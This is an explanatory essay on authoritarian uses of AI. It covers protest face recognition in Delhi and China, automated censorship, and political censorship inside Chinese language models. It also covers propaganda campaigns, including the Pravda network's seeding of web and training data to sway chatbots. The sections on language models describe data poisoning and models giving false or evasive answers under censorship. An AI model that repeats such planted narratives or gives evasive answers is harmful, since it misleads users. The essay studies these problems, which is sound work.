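India has an elected government and independent courts, but authorities in its capital used similar equipment on a much larger protest in the summer of 2026. In May the authorities annulled the medical school entrance exam, which about 2.2 million people had taken, because the paper had leaked. Students were already angry with the chief justice, who had compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. A satirical movement, the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), led tens of thousands of people to Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, to demand that the education minister resign.

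Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, report that the police brought drones, a surveillance tower, hired photographers, and a van called Ikshana with eight cameras that matched faces against police databases as people walked by. The software in such vans draws green boxes around faces on a live video feed, according to The Quint. Mehrotra (2026), in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*, reports that the police also set up four face recognition units at the entrances and exits. Officials told Mehrotra that the units searched only for wanted people and known criminals, and had no access to Aadhaar, the national identity database.

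The police later defended themselves before the Supreme Court in an affidavit, which Roy summarises in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each, and that it had not created or kept a profile of everyone present. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* objects that to find those 2,873 people, the software had to turn every other face into a template as well. Both statements may be true, since a system can delete a template moments after making it, but nobody has said whether the police deleted theirs.

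Some of the matches were wrong. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) cites records showing that at least 25 of the 2,873 people were in jail at the time. The total number of wrong matches could be much higher, because a prisoner is the easiest kind of false match to discover. If a wrong match is equally likely to fall on anybody in the database, 25 matches to prisoners imply about 250 wrong matches if one in ten people in the database was in jail, and about 500 if one in twenty was. The true share is not public, and some of the jail records may be out of date. The Hindi-language news outlet Patrika (2026) also mentions a group of 205 flagged people. If all 25 prisoners came from that group, which is unclear, the software was wrong about at least 12 per cent of them.

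On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed all the criminal cases over the students' protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873. The government could therefore still proceed against a protester because the software had confused them with a murderer.

The evidence that police caught people on their way to protests is thinner in Delhi than in Moscow. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw police detain students at a metro station, recognising them from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. Face-matching software does not look for bags, so it sounds as if officers had watched the footage themselves. Delhi's police could probably do what Moscow's do, because their network includes about 25,000 cameras, including those of the metro, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. But no public evidence shows that a face match led to an arrest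 at a station. Before another protest, on 10 October, the police also used older methods. Officers told Hindustan Times (*Deployment, detention, surveillance*, 2026) that they collected organisers' personal details, followed their movements and checked hotel registers. The police also kept the protesters out of Jantar Mantar.

The summer protest, however, succeeded despite the cameras. It ended after the education minister resigned, which Gulf Times called a rare setback for the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Being recognised may have been much less of a threat because so many people took part. The police can visit 50 known activists at home, but not tens of thousands of students whose parents are also angry.

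How much the public is allowed to know largely determines whether Delhi's system counts as an authoritarian practice. India has no statute on police use of face recognition. The Solicitor General told the Delhi High Court "there is no surveillance", although the police had openly described the cameras. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports on a petition that cites the police's admission that they had not assessed the effect on privacy. According to the petition, the police had earlier described the technology as a way to trace missing people and identify the dead. Protesters in Delhi, unlike those in Moscow, still have a court willing to examine such surveillance. In August the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether it was legal, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to examine legality of facial recognition, biometric surveillance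 at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

India is not unusual among countries with elections. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) discusses face recognition at protests and takes its country examples from Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom. It concludes that both democratic and authoritarian governments use such technology in ways that erode human rights.

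### Measuring the effect in China

Individual arrests cannot show whether face recognition reduces the number of protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to find out. The researchers took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. The incidents include protests, public demands and threats, such as calling for a boycott. The researchers also searched 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people. Because its data end in 2020, the study does not cover today's systems or the White Paper protests of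 2022.

Comparing places before and after they bought the software would overstate its effect. Suppose a city usually has five protests a quarter, then has twenty, and the alarmed police buy face recognition. The next quarter there are six. Protests would probably have fallen even without the software, because twenty was unusually high. Comparing cities with and without the software would understate its effect, because the police buy most where there is most unrest.

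Beraja and colleagues found that the police buy AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (typically a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, purchases of police AI in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of figures is spread. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

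The study used weather to separate cause from coincidence, because weather can affect whether a crowd gathers, while police purchases don't affect the weather. Beraja and colleagues took 18 weather measurements from each area, including rain, wind and visibility, and a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it mattered on days when people in other places were already protesting, presumably because only then were there people whose decision to protest could depend on the weather.

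This gave them a measure of how favourable each quarter had been to unrest, regardless of what the local police were doing. They could then test whether favourable conditions produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by more than half where the police had bought more of both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software did not suppress unrest.

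The quarter is a rough figure. In the simplest version of the calculation, the plausible effect ranges from almost none to a cut of about a half, though versions that allow for local population give somewhat firmer results. In ordinary weather, places with more police AI had hardly any less unrest than others, and places with more AI and cameras together had somewhat more, probably because the police had bought them where they expected trouble. The study therefore shows that face recognition dampens surges in unrest, but not how much less unrest China has overall.

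Prefectures that bought the software may have differed from the rest in other ways, since the weather did not decide which ones bought it. Beraja and colleagues tested several of these possible differences. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government. Past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders did not explain it either. The tests rule out many explanations, but not every other measure that a worried police force might take at the same time.

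A year after buying the software, the police were also hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrol. This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's need for enforcers, at least slightly.

### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues also followed companies after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products, such as a visual recognition system for shops, were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

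A likely reason is that police video gives a company more faces, filmed in worse conditions, than any private customer could, and the company can apply what it learns to other products. Contracts with non-police agencies in the same places generally raised a firm's output less, although the difference was uncertain in a version of the analysis that accounted for firm and contract size.

Many economists have thought that dictatorship discourages invention because inventors fear the ruler will take what they make. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible exception, in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and the better technology makes the ruler more secure. They caution that China's stability does not depend mainly on AI, and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression. The Soviet Union also generously supported the aerospace engineering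 it needed, but it still collapsed.

### Cameras without recognition

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from much larger and more detailed data. Its researchers used image-recognition software to locate cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 places in China. They linked these locations to 136,330 protests and to records of which cities had bought face recognition.

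Cities with more face recognition had markedly fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Protesters seem to have moved a short distance away from the most heavily watched spots, since there were fewer protests within 200 metres of them, possibly a few more between 200 and 400 metres away, and no difference beyond that.

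The researchers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of power. A visible camera makes people restrain themselves, but only while they are in front of it. Face recognition gives the police a name, so they can go to an organiser's home before the next protest. The Moscow cases fit this well. Vyborov's problem was that every camera in the metro could identify him after one rally, not that a camera could see him at the rally itself.

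The two Chinese studies measured cameras and protests differently, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. But the newer one reports only an association across cities, and it has nothing like the older study's use of weather to separate cause from coincidence. A city that buys face recognition may also have more police, richer residents or a party secretary who is more worried about unrest.

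### Watching the watchers

Officials still have to visit protest organisers in person, and in Xinjiang tired officials ended up inventing answers on their forms. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that the Chinese government has found a way round this problem with what Zhang calls a two-layer panopticon. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* summarises the theory. One layer monitors the public, and the other monitors street-level staff such as the police and the "grid workers", who each keep an eye on a small block of households and settle disputes there.

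Grid workers must now carry smartphones that report their position, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Other staff wear body cameras. Using a dataset of 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found that cities that monitored grid workers in this way had fewer protests. Zhang adds that such monitoring is cheaper than mass surveillance and that the public minds it less.

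If this is right, it makes it harder for enforcers to quietly stop enforcing, which is an old problem for authoritarian rulers. It works better for some tasks than others. A phone can prove that a grid worker stood outside a flat at three o'clock, but not that the worker asked the right question inside or reported the answer honestly.

Zhang's result also makes the other two harder to interpret, because a city that spends heavily on face recognition may well buy trackers for its grid workers in the same year. Part of the fall in protests that researchers credit to the cameras could then be due to the grid workers' phones.

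### Protests that continue, and protests nobody counts

Protest in China is not dying out, though one might expect it to be if face recognition were very effective. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor*, which collects cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, recorded 14,347 cases of dissent between June 2022 and December 2025. Most were gatherings in public places. It recorded 5,343 cases in 2025, 44 per cent more than the year before.

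There might have been even more protests without the technology, so these figures do not refute the studies. The subject of the protests is probably more important. In the last quarter of 2025 workers led 54 per cent of them and property owners 22 per cent. Typically, a group of builders gathers outside a company's office to demand wages before the Lunar New Year holiday. Their employer already knows their names and they want officials to notice them, so face recognition adds little. It threatens people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone holding up a blank sheet of paper, and wage protests can increase greatly even while such people are afraid. The wage protesters are not safe either. Freedom House documented some form of repression in at least 25 per cent of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13 per cent in 2023.

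All these counts miss protests, and not at random. Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that censors had removed two-thirds of them, including 80 per cent of those about protests in Beijing and 79 per cent of those about protests in Xinjiang. The real rates must be higher, because the researchers could check only posts that had stayed up long enough to be found. If censorship is heaviest in the places with the most surveillance, those places will look calmer than they are, and face recognition will seem more effective at preventing protest than it is. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which is somewhat reassuring because censors probably treat the three differently. But their news-based count for seven years is less than twice the number that Freedom House found in 2025 alone, so it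 covers a small and possibly unusual part of the total.

Displacement can also distort a comparison of cities. If organisers respond to the cameras in one city by meeting in the next, the cameras will appear to have reduced protest even though the total number of protests has not changed. The street-view study could detect people moving a few hundred metres, but a move to another prefecture, or from a public square to a group chat, would be much harder to detect.

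Police can trace protesters who hide their faces through their phones. In December 2022 The New York Times described a man who went to a White Paper protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in some bushes when he thought plain-clothes officers were following him. The police called him the next day. They knew his phone had been in the area, and about twenty minutes later three officers were at his door. A police force that buys face recognition is likely to have phone tracking as well, so none of the Chinese studies can establish with much confidence how many of the missing protests the cameras prevented.

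## Chinese censorship with and inside language models

When the police fail to prevent a protest, censors can still keep most people from hearing about it. In China, AI now does much of the routine work of deleting posts. Chinese companies also have to censor their own language models, which people increasingly use to find information. A censored model can give millions of people the same evasive or false answer, and they may not notice.

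### How a post disappears

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), uses a case from WeChat to show that automatic censorship covers private chats as well as public posts. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

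Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users write, so companies do most of the censoring. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the process in products that Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell to smaller firms. A filter first checks each post, including any words in pictures or speech, against lists of banned words. Other software then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system blocks the post or slows its spread. Human reviewers decide doubtful cases, and their decisions become training examples for the software. The platform can also leave a post up but rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it.

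Coded language is the main reason companies still need the reviewers. A filter learns from posts already labelled acceptable or forbidden. Once people know a phrase is forbidden, they switch to a pun, a word that sounds the same, or a cartoon bear that stands for Xi. At first the software has only seen the new expression used innocently. A reviewer who follows the news and gets the joke can label it so that the filter learns it, but by then people may be using another. In CIVICUS's March 2026 interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Ryan compares this to Whac-a-Mole.

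Law adds that repression makes the filters less effective, because frightened people write less about politics and so provide fewer examples to learn from. The authorities could train the software on Chinese posts from X or Facebook instead, but people there have less reason to use coded language. Law therefore advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write as plainly as they can, so that the censors don't learn new code words from them.

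Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is newsworthy. The researchers expect better AI to reduce the need for such people. That seems likely for catching puns, since a language model has been trained on far more of them than any filter trained only on posts. It is less likely for keeping up with changes in what the party objects to, because somebody has to tell the software about them.

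The results are easiest to see on Douyin. Freedom House used a program to look for 2,970 protest posts there on 19 and 20 January 2026, and two-thirds had disappeared. The posts dated from June to December 2025. The share missing was about the same for every month, although the June posts were half a year older than the December ones. Censors therefore seem to do most of their deleting soon after a post appears.

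They also appear to be selective. They removed 81 per cent of posts that showed violence against protesters and 80 per cent of those about petitioners. The third that survived may include many ordinary wage disputes, which the government regards as less dangerous. Freedom House could not tell whether software or a person deleted any particular post.

### The rules for language models

China's rules for language models date from August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that, for example, harms the nation's image.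 In 2024, 238 services registered.

A company must submit its guidelines for vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. CAC staff reportedly test the model themselves.

A national standard from 2025, described by Ryan and colleagues, sets numerical thresholds for the political requirements. Companies must exclude any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable". They must then check at least 4,000 items from each body of data by hand, and 96 per cent must pass. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions shows that the government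 does not want models that avoid every difficult subject, which would be useless to business. But it defines harmful questions broadly. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values, along with a question about how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law.

Political limits can enter a model at three points, the earliest of which is the training data. Chinese websites contain plenty of state media and, after decades of deletion, little about forbidden events. Some of this material also reaches foreign models. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in Nature in which Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media.

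Censorship can also enter during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, when people rate the model's answers and the company adjusts it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Both this and the earlier training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the limits remain in downloaded copies. A company can also put filters around the model on its own servers to block questions or cut off answers, but a downloaded copy does not include them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes between limits in the weights and filters on the servers using R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

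Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship was partly in its weights. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that other companies' models classified as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these prompts. It gave a stock statement favourable to China 97 per cent of the time and refused outright only 3 per cent of the time, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

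### Tests with pictures

Ryan and colleagues tested whether the limits also apply to pictures. They showed 200 images to four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's VL2) and, for comparison, to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the images concerned 12 sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre, Tibet, Taiwan, party leaders and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest were controls. They asked each model, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning, making each request three times.

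They also ran Qwen and GLM through different hosting companies, which helps to distinguish refusals caused by a host's filters from those that come from the model itself. Through Alibaba's own international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. Through an American host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese (standard on the mainland) and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese (standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Most of the refusals in English therefore came from Alibaba's filters, while many of those in Chinese came from the model. GLM refused often through its maker's service but hardly ever through an American host.

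Alibaba's filters also seem to react to protest in general. Qwen refused 15 per cent of a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, when accessed through Alibaba's service, but none when accessed through the American host.

Ernie almost never refused, but it often left things out or favored the government's position. When asked in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned the group's persecution, but when asked in simplified Chinese, it warned the user to resist cults. All four Chinese models tended to avoid words such as "crackdown" when describing pictures of Tiananmen, while GPT-5 and Gemini used such words more often.

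Some of these omissions may have causes other than censorship. DeepSeek's model was small and may not have recognised what the pictures showed. GPT-5 would not name Hu Jintao, China's former president, probably because of a privacy rule, but that answer alone could be mistaken for political censorship. The comparison between hosts is much stronger evidence because it uses the same model and pictures.

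### Tests with questions

Pan and Xu's study, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Chinese and foreign models on political questions. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

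They also counted completely inaccurate answers, defined as those that left out the essential facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

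Chinese training data could explain some of this without any deliberate censorship. If so, the same model should behave much better in English, but Pan and Xu found that switching languages mattered far less than switching from a Chinese to an American model. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it has university origins. The study cannot prove the cause, and three of its four Chinese models date from 2023.

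Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a cleverer design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. If a model refuses one version and accepts another, the activity itself cannot be the reason. These are the percentages that four Chinese and four American models refused in English:

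| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| An invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |

Moonshot's model Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels when the city was Chinese. The American models were also more cautious about China, though much less so than Kimi, and the study does not establish why.

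Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request was for help organising people or only expressing an opinion. The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of organising requests and 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the purpose was to support the government. Kuran's theory of protest explains why a ruler might want even these requests refused, since people who have learned to gather in support of the government can also gather against it.

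The Chinese models also refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government. They did not refuse because they confused criticism with organising, since three of the four models correctly recognised mere criticism 95 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The official test questions may partly explain the refusals, because a company that trains its model to pass them has to treat a good deal of criticism as forbidden.

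In Chinese, 23 per cent of the models' answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to a government office. In English, 2 per cent did. Users probably find such answers harder to recognise as censorship than a refusal.

### Chinese models abroad

Many Chinese companies let anyone download and change their models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that one of these, Kimi K3, ranked third on a leading index of AI models in August, behind two Claude models. Colville and colleagues found that in the first half of 2025, 39 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on China's Qwen models. Licences often do not require a company to say which model it started from, so people may use a Chinese model without knowing it.

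A Chinese model's political limits can survive when another company adapts it. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, built a model on Qwen. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one answer said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. They tested ten companies' models, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. They asked each question only a few times and judged the answers by reading them, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how often users encounter it.

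How much censorship a user meets also depends on the language and the version of the model. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. But Colville and colleagues got propaganda-style answers about Xinjiang and Taiwan from the downloadable version. The company's international website, where the model could search the internet, was more balanced on some subjects. With Qwen, by contrast, the company's filters had made the model more restrictive.

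Developers can remove some of the censorship by retraining a model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen models 90 questions on censored subjects. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had learned the facts. Training them to be honest about unrelated subjects made their answers on the censored ones more truthful. No method the researchers tried removed every falsehood.

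Another approach is to train a new model on a Chinese model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT did this with a recent DeepSeek model. The original answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that evidence showed they existed. CTGT compared only one pair of models and sells related services. It designed the new model for financial reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about models that learn from DeepSeek's answers on politics.

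Removing a model's refusals is easier than removing its slant. After R1 came out, developers released "uncensored" versions that answered the forbidden questions, but Colville and colleagues say the answers still favoured the official view. This would be expected if R1 had learned to give stock statements far more often than to refuse. Retraining can correct much of the slant too, but it costs money, and a company that wants a cheap model for customer service has little reason to check its answers about Tibet.

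### What censorship costs the ruler

A government that censors may also mislead itself. Yang and Roberts argued in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that repression distorts the data from which a government's AI learns, the same problem Law describes in the filters. Farrell, Newman and Wallace had gone further in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, warning that AI could repeat a dictator's own assumptions back to them with an air of objectivity, leading to worse decisions and then to worse data. This would recreate the dictator's information problem, with AI misleading the ruler as frightened advisers do.

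Leaders can learn from criticism which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. Older Chinese censorship preserved some of this information. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors left much harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together. Liu and colleagues argue that the information is lost when a model refuses mere criticism.

That is only partly right, because a refusal does not delete the request. If a woman in Henan asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint about a hospital and it refuses, the company can still keep a record of what she asked, just as a platform can keep a copy of a post it deletes. The state could read both. But it would not receive the finished complaint, which might have reached an honest official, and in time people would learn not to make such requests, so the state would lose those too.

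A natural objection to this argument is that a state can keep uncensored models for itself, which would not be difficult. The registration rules apply to services for the public, foreign models can be downloaded, and Casademunt and colleagues' results suggest that Chinese models already contain many of the suppressed facts. A ministry could use an uncensored model to get an accurate account of why foreign governments imposed sanctions over Xinjiang. No public evidence shows whether any Chinese ministry has one.

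An uncensored model could describe what happened in 1989, because people abroad have written about it at length. But it could not describe what people in Henan think of their government if they have never dared to write it down, and data from abroad would not help much. The argument that AI will mislead dictators is therefore fairly weak for facts that outsiders have recorded, and much stronger for the private views of a frightened population.

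Officials would also have to use the uncensored model and pass on its answers. Colville and colleagues report that DeepSeek has become the usual model in Chinese government services, and that its answers have moved closer to the official line since then. Even if the leadership in Beijing had an uncensored model, much of what it knows about the provinces would still come from local officials, who may be using the censored version and have their own reasons for leaving out bad news.

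## Propaganda by language model: campaigns and persuasion experiments

Until recently, a person had to write each piece of propaganda. A language model can write it for almost nothing, in most languages, and differently for each reader. A Chinese company and a pro-Russian network of websites are the usual examples of what governments might do with this. It is harder to show whether such material changes anyone's mind, but researchers published two unusually large experiments on the question in 2026.

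### What the GoLaxy papers prove

The state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion for the Chinese government. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal papers, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. An employee angry about pay and conditions seems to have leaked them.

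The papers describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of it by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. The system is supposed to track political events and the mood on social media, then identify influential people. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy claims to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users to about 3,000 key people and just over 100 opinion leaders. The system then writes material for a particular audience and posts it through hundreds of fake accounts, which staff control from one dashboard.

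The evidence is strongest for the profiling. GoLaxy's database held 170 files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. There is also some evidence of campaigns. During China's covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for the government's policy, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). In December 2023, weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. Doublethink Lab also found four accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

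None of these campaigns required a language model. The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether GoPro had ever written and distributed propaganda automatically, or how well the campaigns had worked. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023 and predate the DeepSeek models that GoLaxy now advertises. The description of GoPro comes from a pitch, apparently to the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, and people who write pitches have reason to present plans as finished products. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or working on any election, but it began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

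Goldstein and a colleague, Brett Benson, nevertheless wrote in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025) that GoLaxy was already running such operations with humanlike bots and psychological profiles. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, more cautiously reports that the false accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be in testing. Language models make posts cheaper to produce, but GoLaxy still had to give each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, because Western platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

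OpenAI, which sells language models, has published better evidence that Chinese campaigns use them. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned. In another case, a ChatGPT user who appeared to be linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to draft a status report on covert campaigns. It mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, so AI was helping a large staff rather than replacing it. The campaigns also used DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines.

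### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model whose developers filter out Russian propaganda, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The articles were apparently meant to reach language models rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

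Such articles can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they may find a Pravda page and summarise it. The chatbot's owner can prevent this by blocking the site. A developer may also have trained the model on such pages, in which case they have affected its weights and blocking the site will not help.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, ran the best-known audit in March 2025. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the audit used 15 claims and that the chatbots gave no answer in another 18 per cent of cases.

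Other researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and found little evidence of grooming. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sources. Much of the gap between these results and NewsGuard's probably comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard usually presents each claim in a neutral form, as a leading question, and as a request from somebody who wants to spread it, so its figure partly measures how readily chatbots help a propagandist. The second team also considered "data voids", subjects so obscure that hardly any reliable page covers them. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may repeat Pravda because it finds nothing else. If so, ordinary users would rarely see the false claims, and publishing reliable articles on those subjects would help.

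Neither audit could show whether Pravda had got into the training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl covers roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up only one page in 50,000.

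DFRLab's evidence doesn't establish its prediction that this will almost certainly skew future models. The training data for the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. Given an opening sentence, the model could complete an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. It could not do this for articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, were empty in the archive because their text loads through a script that the crawler does not run. Whether propaganda gets into a model therefore seems to depend a good deal on luck.

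### State media in training data

Governments may be able to influence language models without planting text, because their ordinary media already make up a large part of the web in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media account for as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. A model that can write Uyghur may therefore have learned much of the language from media run by the Chinese government, which has detained large numbers of Uyghurs.

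In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public collection of training text with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app. About 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in the collection shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still leave most of the material in.

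The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect, so the change did not come only from training on more Chinese news. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the retrained one answered that it was not, citing the "people's democracy".

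Commercial models show a similar pattern. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the study's companion website, reports that nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, one of the researchers, found the same relationship in current models. The cross-country evidence is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations.

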